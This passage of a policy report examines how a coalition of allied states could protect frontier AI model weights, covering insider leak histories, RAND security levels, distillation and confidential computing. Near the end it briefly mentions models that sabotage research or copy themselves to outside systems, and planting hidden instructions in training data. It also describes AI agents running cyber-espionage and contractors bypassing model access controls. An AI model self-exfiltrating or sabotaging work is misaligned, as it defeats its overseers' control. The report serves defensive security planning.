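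*United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment, describes how Ding avoided immediate detection. Google logged transfers of files to outside accounts. Ding copied text from the source files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. He began in May 2022. In December 2023 Google noticed only a later batch of uploads, and an investigator accepted his signed statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. Security cameras showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

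A jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out those seven counts. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to hand secrets to officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts, calling them a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay more than 189,000 dollars, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is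 Linwei Ding?*

The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four other Chinese firms, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

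### Leak rates by nationality

| Person | Who vetted him | First leak to discovery, roughly | How investigators found him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Britain | 8 years | American codebreaking, then his confession |
| Nunn May | Britain | Under a year | Soviet defector |
| Maclean | Britain, barely | 15 years | American codebreaking |
| Hall | United States | 6 years | American codebreaking |
| Greenglass | United States | 5 years | Another spy's confession |
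| Delisle | Canada | 4 years | Surveillance and an FBI tip |
| Snowden | United States, through a private firm | A year | He named himself |
| Teixeira | United States | A year | His leaks became public |
| Ding | Google | 19 months | Google's investigators |

The table lists four people cleared by allies and four cleared by the United States, but the even split means very little because these are famous cases, not a random sample. Well over a million Americans hold top-secret clearances, several times as many as in any partner country, so the United States should have more leakers even if its people are just as trustworthy.

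Los Alamos allows a fairer comparison, since both nationalities worked there on the same secret. The British mission had about two dozen members. The American workforce kept growing, but 2,500 is a reasonable round figure for 1945. Historians have identified one spy among the British and three among the Americans: Hall, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, an army technician. That is about 4.2 per cent of the British and 0.12 per cent of the Americans, which makes the British rate about 35 times as high. It would still be many times higher if the American workforce were half or twice as large.

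Chance alone could produce such a gap, but it is unlikely. If nationality had made no difference and four spies had been scattered at random among the 2,524 people, the probability of at least one being among the British would have been about 4 per cent. This is weaker evidence against the British than it looks, because people only make the comparison because they already know about Fuchs. If Peierls had hired somebody else in 1941, the known British rate would be zero, and the same method would lead people to conclude that allies were perfectly safe.

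The two groups also did different jobs. Nearly all the British were experienced scientists who worked close to the design of the bomb, while the American total includes clerks and machinists. If 500 Americans had comparable access and Hall was the only spy among them, the American rate rises to 0.2 per cent, and the probability that chance alone would put at least one of the two spies in the British group rises to about 9 per cent. On this evidence the British mission was probably riskier per head, but the evidence does not support a numerical estimate of how much riskier.

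Undetected spies could change any of these figures. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified Seborer only in 2019, more than 70 years after the war, which raised the number of known American spies at Los Alamos by half. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who worked with Nunn May in Canada, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, and historians still argue about whether he had been a spy. Venona codebreakers read only a small share of the Soviet messages, and many of the cover names in them have never been matched to a person. The undetected spies may not be spread evenly between nationalities, because investigators after 1945 had good reasons to look hard at foreign scientists.

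The combined rate may matter more to a coalition than the difference between nationalities. Four spies among about 2,500 people over two and a half years is roughly 600 per million people per year, more than twice the highest of the three leak rates that Grimes estimated from exposed conspiracies. Communism was exceptionally appealing to educated people in those years, so the figure is probably too high for a project today. But it suggests that when a capable state is recruiting, a secret can leak much faster than Grimes's preferred rate implies.

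### How they got access and kept it

American reliance on British vetting is the usual explanation for why Fuchs was cleared, and it is partly right. Britain told Groves that Fuchs had been cleared but didn't give him the evidence. If his officers had seen the information from Germany, they could at least have asked about it. But Fuchs had lived in Britain since 1933, so a separate American check would have had to draw on British files. American vetting also passed Hall and Greenglass, whose politics were easier for Americans to discover. Both countries were short of physicists and were looking mainly for German spies while the Soviet Union was an ally. To do better, a coalition would need to share adverse information as well as clearance decisions. Sharing that information is legally awkward, and it would reveal to each partner how the others investigate their citizens.

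The gap is wider for AI because most people with access work for companies and hold no clearance. *AI Security Priorities* lists personnel vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the field's priorities. A partner that shares insights with an American company today relies on the company's own checks, just as Groves relied on MI5's.

Vetting also has to look for the right motive. The atomic spies acted out of conviction much more than for money, though Soviet officers liked to pay agents because paid agents found it harder to stop. Conviction often leaves evidence in a person's political past, and investigators who took that evidence seriously could have stopped several of these men. Delisle took regular payments but blamed the collapse of his marriage, Teixeira wanted admiration, and Snowden believed that the public had a right to know. A search for foreign sympathies would have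 missed all three. Ding seems to have wanted a successful company. Commercial motives are likely to be more common in AI than in atomic weapons, because a stolen method has buyers outside government and the legal risk is smaller. The sentencing guidelines in Ding's case recommended at most six months, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026).

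Several of these leakers could reach far more than their jobs required. Snowden and Teixeira maintained computer systems and had no need to read the intelligence stored on them. Ding's case is less clear. The indictment describes trade secrets restricted to employees whose duties related to them, but his lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's staff and contractors, as Infobae reports. The jury convicted him, but the verdict does not settle how wide the access was. Narrower access would have done much less to limit what Fuchs could leak, because he needed to understand the bomb to work on it. This was Peierls's point about the half-way house. Canadian researchers invited to help design a coalition's next model would likewise need to understand it.

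Slow reporting gave some of the spies extra years. In 1946, while following up Gouzenko's documents, Canadian police found Fuchs's name in the address book of a mathematician they had arrested. The FBI received a copy, but nobody acted on it until 1949. In Maclean's case, British officials did not tell the FBI about their main suspect, while Kim Philby, a Soviet agent serving as the British intelligence liaison officer in Washington, followed the investigation and got a warning to Maclean. Canada's security service was reportedly watching Delisle for months but kept its file from the police to protect its methods from disclosure in court, so the FBI had to alert them. Teixeira's supervisors noticed him taking notes on classified material months before his arrest and did not report it properly.

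Intelligence services have reasons to withhold warnings, since a warning can expose a source, embarrass a government or, as Philby's role shows, reach the suspect. A coalition could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on a very short list of people who must be told about a suspected insider, and how soon. It would also need the power to suspend a person's access on suspicion alone, because evidence can be too secret to use in court, as it was against Fuchs and Hall.

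## Security against a state attacker across several countries

A state that fails to recruit an insider has other ways to reach the weights. RAND listed 38 routes to theft in nine groups, including software flaws, stolen passwords, tampered hardware, eavesdropping, bribery and armed break-ins. Eight are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or lone insiders. Strong defences on one route do not close the others. If somebody leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, for example, a thief can take that copy without breaching the defences around the main one.

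### What SL4 and SL5 require

RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 must also have everything SL3 requires. To reach SL3, a company should keep the weights on a few monitored systems and let staff use the model only through software that makes them hard to copy. It should also have two independent layers of defence, so that a thief who gets through one still faces the other.

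The number of layers rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a leading state may know many zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers have not yet found. Monitoring software and a few extra layers may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but RAND doubts that they would stop one with fifty. Companies therefore have to build their most important protections into hardware from SL4 upwards. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read.

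RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of a detailed design, and covers only the measures that take years to prepare. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted security staff at companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

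| Requirement | SL4, from RAND in 2024 | SL5, from Thiergart and colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Isolated storage | "Weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connections |
| People | Strict control and logging of all access | Two fully cleared people present at all times; joint approval for operations on weights |
| Connections | Hardware limits on the rate of output | Limits low enough to make theft impractically slow; larger transfers only on encrypted drives |
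| Building | More guards; no personal devices near the weights | Sealed and shielded rooms with double-door entry |
| Hardware | Audited and validated devices | Chips that run only approved code and resist physical tampering |
| Vetting | Advanced insider-threat programme; occasional integrity tests | Full background disclosure, interviews for sensitive posts, and new checks every 13 months for the most sensitive |

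The limit on output works because weights are much larger than the answers a model gives. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the enclave can send out only ten kilobytes a second, a thief who had beaten every other defence would still need more than six years to send them out. The same limit would let about 50 researchers each receive 50 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes per token. A limit high enough for a public service that writes a million tokens a second would be useless, because a thief could send out the weights in less than six days.

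RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. With these invented figures, each side could be right about some kinds of use. A coalition would also have to set its limits jointly. If five enclaves each had the same model and the same limit, a thief inside all five could finish stealing the weights in about 15 months.

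Thiergart and colleagues design mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access. Designing for internal use avoids the need to connect the model to the internet. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders could not extract its weights. A model behind SL5 defences could therefore serve its developers, but probably not ministries in Tokyo or The Hague over an ordinary connection.

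The chips are another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues want a chip that controls access to its own memory, so that a thief who has taken over the surrounding computer cannot read the weights. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that protection depends on the computer's main processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not plan for physical attacks. Chip designers have to include these features before production starts, so a government that decides it needs SL5 cannot get suitable chips right away.

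### Where AI developers stand

In 2024 Belfield judged that no company had reached SL3. The same year, the essay series Situational Awareness reported that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best-protected laboratory, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Both statements are too old to describe the companies' present defences.

In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She said that a few might have adopted some SL4 measures, that others were much further behind, and that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops. She based this on her impressions from working with the companies. As co-leader of the task force, she has a reason to stress the gap, but she also has better access than most outsiders. The companies do not publish enough for anyone to check her estimate.

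In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect weights against most attackers. Anthropic does not promise that the standard will stop a leading state that specifically targets the company. Anthropic explains that its policy at the time required stricter safeguards against theft for more capable models. The company has since placed more emphasis on published risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes rules for outside review of these reports. An ally deciding whether to trust the company would learn more from such a review than from a promise, but reviewing a risk report is much less thorough than a full security inspection.

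An incident at Anthropic in 2026 shows how suppliers widen the attack surface. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key to Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but a state would have had weeks to look for a way further in and would have tried harder to avoid notice.

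Much of what SL5 needs still did not exist in July 2026. *AI Security Priorities* lists a tamper-proof hardware module for weights and a common method for auditing AI companies among the field's most important tasks. It also concludes that no single company can handle state attackers. Several of its contributors work for a firm that sells security assessments, but its conclusion about states agrees with RAND's. The best-defended companies are probably at about SL3, with some SL4 measures. A coalition formed now would start with weights that a determined state could plausibly steal from the lead state itself.

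### A second site in another country

The French request for licensed weights is the hardest case, because France wants a copy on its own soil. Thiergart and colleagues allow enclaves in several places if every building meets the full standard and no network directly connects two enclaves. Each new model would therefore have to cross the Atlantic on encrypted drives. Training a single model on both sides of the Atlantic might be impossible, because the chips would have to exchange far more data than the output limits allow. Their draft leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

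| Requirement | What money can buy | What depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Shielded rooms, alarms, guards | The host government's promise not to enter or seize the site |
| Hardware | Approved chips, encryption devices from two makers, a testing laboratory | Access to government-only equipment; prompt word of any flaw a partner finds |
| Vetting | Investigators, interviews, monitoring | Damaging information from police and intelligence files |
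| Inspection | Inspectors and automatic records | Entry at short notice |
| Incident reporting | Shared alarms and a staffed control room | Early warnings that may embarrass the host or expose a source |
| Hiring law | Legal advice; higher pay for staff who accept restrictions | Fair use of any power to reject people by nationality |

France could afford the building. As a nuclear power, it also has long experience of guarding secret sites.

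Hardware also depends partly on money, but some of the best equipment is not for general sale. The American government and its contractors can use encryption devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft. The United States would have to share these devices or accept French equivalents after testing them. Two national laboratories testing the same chips separately might catch more tampering than one, but only if they shared their findings.

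Some of the hardware checks would let the United States supervise the site remotely. The chips can prove cryptographically which software they are running, so American officials could confirm that the French machines had not loaded unapproved code. But the chips also accept only firmware (their built-in control software) signed by the manufacturer, so France would still depend on an American company for updates. France wants a copy that no foreign government can switch off, and closer American supervision would reduce the independence it gains from having one.

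Vetting depends on trust much more than hardware does. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme, which uses a long disclosure form and records that a company may lawfully consult, the strongest imitation of a government clearance that private companies can manage. They doubt that it is enough for SL5, and they list equal standards for foreign citizens and overseas offices as an unsolved problem. A French company could copy the form and hire good investigators, but it could not buy a French intelligence file, and American officials could see that file only if the French service agreed. Fuchs got through this same gap, and a formal agreement to accept each other's clearances would not close it.

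The two-person rule is a partial remedy. One American and one French custodian could hold separate parts of the key that unlocks the weights, so neither could move them alone. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit two people vetted by different governments. The rule is weaker against a flaw in the system that locks the weights, and it would fail if the host government forced both custodians to cooperate.

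The American draft would need the most change on inspection. It lets a company's own security chief certify the site, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much such a certificate is worth. For a site abroad it would be worth very little, because the certifiers would be the people whose work the coalition needs to check. The lead state would want its own inspectors, with a right to enter at short notice. France would probably ask for the same right in America, and neither country likes to let foreigners into its most secret buildings. Inspectors also see how the defences work, so each one is another person a hostile intelligence service could target.

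A coalition would need to agree on what counts as an incident before one happened. Anthropic (2026), in a proposal for American regulation, includes unauthorised removal or malicious alteration of a model's weights among the "critical safety incidents". That definition is sensible for a law, but allies would need to report earlier, because by the time a partner has confirmed a theft, the thief has the weights. They would need to report suspicions, such as an unexplained transfer or a custodian's hidden foreign contact. Sites could send each other their alarm records automatically, but people would have to decide to report that a trusted colleague is under suspicion, and earlier cases suggest that services often delay.

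Staff security is a political problem as well as one of trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that American anti-discrimination rules already prevent companies from vetting applicants rigorously. Thiergart and colleagues add that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit staff monitoring. A site in France would also have to follow French employment law and European data-protection law. Requiring staff to report foreign contacts and travel, or limiting where they can work next, might need new legislation, which a parliament could refuse to pass.

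The host state is the hardest problem. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker who has to work in secret, but RAND warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A host government can openly send police to seize the weights, so physical security would not protect a copy held in France from the French state. American officials would have to judge whether a future French government might take the weights, and they could not test that judgement in advance. For a close ally the danger may well be small, but it is a separate risk that a rating of SL4 or SL5 does not cover.

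### How AI hacking tools change the threat

RAND ranks attackers by their people, time and money. AI that is good at hacking can do some of the people's work, so a small group can carry out attacks that once needed a large one. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases in the report run from December 2025 to August 2026, and the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against harmful cyber work. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could remove those safeguards and use the model to attack the next target.

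The change is partly in how attackers combine known techniques. In another report, Anthropic describes an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025. It gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although the number of techniques was typical of a medium-risk attacker. The campaign stood out because an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, ran the stages of the attack. These are Anthropic's own accounts of misuse that it caught, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

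AI can also find new flaws. Thiergart reported in May 2025 that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Until then, specialists had considered this fairly difficult for a model. If such discoveries become easy, a criminal group could collect the stock of zero-days that RAND associates with states.

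If each attempt takes fewer resources, an attacker can make more of them, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds, as with repeated attacks on a coalition's weakest site. If each independent attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, a team that makes 50 attempts with AI instead of five without it raises its chance of succeeding at least once from about 10 to about 64 per cent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because failed attempts warn the defenders and many attempts would rely on the same flaw.

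AI cannot give a criminal group the legal cover, interception powers and recruiting officers that a state provides. A group with excellent hacking tools would therefore move closer to OC4 in digital attacks but not in physical ones. The strongest states already have the people, so AI would probably help them mainly by letting them run more top-quality operations at once. This would weaken one of the few things in a coalition's favour, which is that any state can mount only a small number of OC5 operations.

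Defenders can use AI too. RAND expects a company at SL4 to have a team that finds zero-days in its own systems, and to cut its software down until people can check all the critical parts. AI could do much of that checking. Defenders have the source code, which outside attackers often lack, and can repair a flaw before anyone uses it. *AI Security Priorities* lists research into AI that writes more secure code among the ten most important tasks, but warns that AI-written programs can spread faults quickly.

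Whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI that finds software flaws will depend on how fast each site makes repairs. If an American model finds a flaw in software that five countries share, the slowest partner remains exposed after the other four have fixed it, and an attacker who studies the repair may learn where the flaw was. Repairs to an enclave may also be slow because staff must test and sign all new code before it runs there. That delay is tolerable if the enclave has very little software and no outside connection, which is a strong reason to limit both. The lead state could help by checking its partners' systems with its best models, though the partners would have to give an American model access to their security code.

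A capable model can also become an insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to prepare for models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves to outside systems. The draft has no measures specifically for this, although its limits on output and joint approval rules should help. Outside data may contain hidden instructions or faults intended to corrupt a model, so the draft requires staff to keep it in a separate area until it passes screening. According to the draft, current screening cannot reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. Every partner that contributes training data would add to this problem, even if it never had access to the weights.

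### Whether SL5 is attainable

Specialists disagree about whether SL5 is necessary or even possible. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. *Situational Awareness* cites an unnamed security expert who believed that China could probably steal the weights from a private company if that were its first priority, even after a crash programme of improvements. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would reduce the chance to single digits. This is one person's estimate from 2024, and government agencies have also lost important secrets. Even if it is right, a 5 per cent chance of theft at each of several sites would add up to a much higher chance overall.

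Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against a superpower implausible. They argue that closing every route to espionage could take years of extreme effort and would slow a country's AI work. They would aim instead for roughly SL3 security, enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who want to release weights for ideological reasons. They worry more about a public release than about theft by China, because terrorists are much more likely than a rival government to build a biological weapon. They also fear that extreme secrecy would make rival states more likely to sabotage the project.

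Hendrycks and colleagues' security target makes sense for a coalition whose main aim is to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. It would not protect a lead over China, which many coalition proposals promise to do. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that no state should try to be the only one with capable AI. Better security would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about the coalition's purpose.

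Their most persuasive argument is about losing talent. At most American AI companies, they write, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers, and many others would struggle to get a clearance. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and notes that an ordinary government background check can take months or years. If a coalition removed everyone it could not clear, many would take their knowledge abroad, possibly to the country whose spies the coalition was trying to stop. Thiergart agrees that American clearances are too slow for the industry and that companies cannot manage with American citizens alone.

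Nevo replies that SL5 need not cover everyone. Most people at a laboratory can do their work without reading the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo's answer is convincing for a project that protects only weights.

It fits the 2026 draft less well. Thiergart and colleagues place both the research network and the enclaves inside secure rooms, where anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort. A laboratory could keep an office in San Francisco, so its engineers would not have to move to the desert. But a researcher who used the best model every day would need either the highest clearance or an escort. This burden would grow as more research depended on that model, and the draft is meant for companies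 where a very large share does.

*Situational Awareness* argues that strict security is worth the slowdown, because a country that keeps its secrets and works at 90 per cent of its former speed is better off than one that loses everything. That comparison is too favourable to strict security, because thieves rarely get everything and losing talent might slow work by much more than a tenth. But SL5 can be useful without being perfect, since a model's lead is temporary and delaying a theft may be enough. Partial measures, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and limiting output, also make theft harder well before a site reaches SL5.

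A few enclaves could probably reach SL5 with government help, but not soon. The task force's target is 2028 or 2029, and meeting it depends on chips and buildings that companies would have to order years ahead. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was already about three years late. A French site is very unlikely to be ready before the first American one, since it would need the same scarce equipment and several agreements that nobody has written yet.

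A coalition could reduce the loss of talent by clearing people whom a purely American project would have to turn away, because British, Canadian and French services can investigate their own citizens far better than American officials can. It could do much less for Chinese researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how Chinese officials might press a researcher who visits home to reveal secrets before they let him leave, and no allied service can remove that pressure. The coalition would have to accept the risk, keep these researchers away from its most valuable secrets, or do without some of the best people in the field.

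## Giving allies use of a model without giving them the weights

Allies can get most of what they want from a frontier model without holding a copy. The Dutch ministries in the hypothetical case need the model's answers, which are the same whether it runs in a data centre in Virginia or in The Hague. A partner site secure enough to protect the weights against a leading state is probably years away, so until then a coalition has to decide which other kinds of access to offer.

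### Six rungs of access

The options form a ladder. Each step up gives the partner more freedom and the lead state less control.

| Rung | What the partner can do | What can leak | Who can switch it off | Can the lead state withdraw it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Learn what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | The results, including any attack methods the testers found | The lead state, by sending no more | No, the partner keeps what it has read |
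| Ordinary hosted access | Send requests over the provider's normal service | Answers, which a copier can use for distillation; the partner's own questions | The provider or its government | Yes, except for saved answers |
| Dedicated instance run by the lead state | Do sensitive work on reserved machines, perhaps with fewer refusals | The same, plus dangerous answers if the provider relaxes the safeguards | The provider or its government | Yes, except for saved answers |
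| Hosted instance on partner soil | Keep its data and computing at home without being able to read the weights | The weights, if someone defeats the chips' protection | The provider, by withholding keys; the host, by cutting the power | Mostly, if the keys expire and the protection has held |
| Licensed weights | Run, adapt and serve the model independently | The weights and any methods a thief can infer from them | The licensed body or its government | Only if the partner cooperates, and nobody can prove that it deleted every copy |
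| Weights with training code | Build successors as well | The weights and many algorithmic insights | The partner | No, its engineers keep the know-how |

The largest loss of control comes between the fourth rung and the fifth. Up to the fourth, the lead state can end access on its own, provided the chips' protection holds. With licensed weights, the fifth rung, it has to ask the partner to stop and trust that it did. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, an American government analysis of openly released weights, explains why: a developer cannot tell how others use weights on their own machines. Hosting models did not keep out hackers working for hostile states, but it did let OpenAI and Microsoft find them and cut them off.

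The lower rungs can support serious work. In 2024 Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, planned to measure how much OpenAI's GPT-4o helped experts with practical biology lab tasks. Testers can do that through hosted access. The British institute in the invented case would probably want a dedicated instance, because testers need to see what a model does with its safeguards off, and no provider would offer that on its public service. Providers can also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, so a partner that wants a model adapted to Japanese law doesn't need the weights.

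However, hosted access makes the partner dependent on the provider. If the provider's government orders it to cut off access, a ministry that has built its work around the model loses it that day. Even friendly countries face this risk. In June 2026, an American directive limiting foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models led the company to disable one temporarily, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026). A war or a severed cable could also cut off access without any government ordering it.

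A coalition could reduce this fear without handing over weights by fixing a notice period for ending access. For a hosted instance on partner soil, the provider could issue keys that last 90 days, so that a political quarrel could not stop the model overnight. The keys would also keep working for a partner that had started to misuse the model, so the right length depends on which danger the members consider worse. For a close ally, a delay of a few months seems reasonable. Nothing short of licensed weights would satisfy a French government that wants a copy nobody can ever switch off.

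### Belfield's two ways to distribute a model

Belfield considers two ways for a joint project to share a finished model. In the first, users in every member country send requests to one central service. In the second, the project securely transfers the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. The licensee adapts the model to local needs and offers hosted access to users in its country.

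He sees the central service as safer against theft and misuse, but mentions efficiency and latency, the delay before an answer arrives, as reasons for local copies. Latency would matter for a drone but hardly for a tax office, and it is a weak reason for most uses. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a request from Paris to Virginia and back needs at least 60 milliseconds, while a frontier model often takes several seconds to answer. Efficiency is a better argument if France has spare electricity and chips and America is short of both, though a hosted instance on French soil would use the same electricity.

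Belfield compares the licensed bodies to power stations that receive uranium shipments. An AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor them to stop them from copying the weights or fine-tuning the model to give it dangerous abilities.

The nuclear system depends on accounting. Inspectors record how much uranium enters a power station, how much is in the reactor and how much leaves as spent fuel, then look for a shortfall. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA tries to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Copying model weights leaves no shortfall, and a two-terabyte model fits on a drive that weighs less than a phone. To be sure that nobody had copied the weights, an inspector would have to know everything that every connected machine had done since the file arrived, and most of that evidence would be in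 the licensed body's own logs.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Power stations need new fuel every year or two, so a supplier can punish cheating by withholding the next delivery, but weights never run out. A government that diverted low-enriched uranium would also still need centrifuges to enrich it further before it could make a bomb, whereas stolen weights are ready to use.

The lead state could make the comparison fit better by licensing something less than its best model. It might send the previous generation, or a version trained without the most dangerous knowledge, and keep the newest model on its own machines. A theft would do the coalition much less harm, and partners would have a reason to behave well, since they would want the next release. But they would always be one step behind, which some would resent.

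Belfield suggests that chips could do part of the inspectors' work. A chip might need a regularly renewed certificate from another party to keep running, or approval from several parties before it starts a large job. Limits on the connections between chips could stop a partner from assembling the ones it received into a cluster for frontier training. The time a chip takes to answer a coded challenge could also show roughly where it is. Belfield says that moving a chip from Europe to China would add a few microseconds of delay, but over that distance the delay would be tens of milliseconds, which is much easier to detect. Because all of these measures control chips, they would not stop someone who had stolen the weights in readable form from running them on other chips.

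### Distillation through an ally's account

Hosted access protects the weights, but each answer gives users material for copying some of the model's ability. To distil a model, the copier writes a large set of questions, collects the model's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains another model to reproduce them. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where the copier can check the answers automatically and discard the wrong ones.

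DeepSeek showed how well distillation works when it distilled its own R1 model in January 2025. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest. The same base model reached 47 per cent when the researchers instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. The experiment was legitimate because DeepSeek used its own model's answers, but the method would work equally well on answers from somebody else's model.

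American developers have accused DeepSeek of doing this. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that disguised the source of the requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published the same month, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000.

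The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, no more than a heavy user might send, so a simple limit on each account would have stopped very little. Anthropic says it linked the accounts through shared internet addresses, payment details and patterns in the requests.

The evidence has serious limits. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse and have argued for tighter controls on China. Neither has published the logs, so outsiders cannot check who sent the requests. The companies also do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese engineer who wants to use their models for ordinary programming has to hide behind a foreign account too. It is also unclear from the figures how much the copiers gained. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Distillation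 on that scale could not replace basic training, but it could replace much of the costly later stage in which a model learns to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek's own experiment used only a twentieth as many examples. DeepSeek's alleged share of the exchanges is less than a fifth of that experiment's total, so Anthropic's models are unlikely to explain most of its success, though it may have taken more from other companies.

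For a coalition, the greater worry is that someone inside an allied network would distil the model, rather than the allied government itself. If a partner gives 50,000 officials access and each sends 20 requests a day on 220 working days, they would send 220 million requests a year. A spy who spread 16 million extra requests across those accounts would add only about 7 per cent to the traffic. The provider would also be reluctant to suspend a friendly ministry's access on suspicion alone.

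Providers can make distillation harder by showing only a summary of the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does, or by comparing requests across many accounts. Comparing requests requires someone to read them, and an allied defence ministry has good reasons not to let an American company do that. The partner's own security service could do the monitoring and send the provider only warnings and totals. That would work if the service is competent and reports promptly, but earlier spy cases give reason to doubt that it would report promptly.

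### A model the host cannot read

A hosted instance in the partner's country depends on confidential computing, a chip feature that decrypts data only inside a protected area. The provider encrypts the weights at its own site and sends them to the partner's data centre. A chip there signs a report of its identity and the exact software it has loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The provider checks the report against a list of approved chips and software. If they match, it sends the key for the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The chip then runs the model, and the partner's staff see only their own requests and the answers.

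The protected area can also hide the partner's requests from the provider, if the partner encrypts them so that only the protected area can open them. That addresses a defence ministry's concern about secrecy but removes the provider's best way of spotting distillation. The members would instead have to agree on monitoring software that runs inside the protected area and let both governments inspect its code.

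Companies already sell something like this. In 2025 Google began to offer its Gemini models on machines in customers' own buildings, with or without an internet connection. It uses the protected mode of Nvidia's chips to shield both the model and the customer's data. A government site that a hostile state is trying to steal from needs much stronger protection than a company that wants to keep its data in-house.

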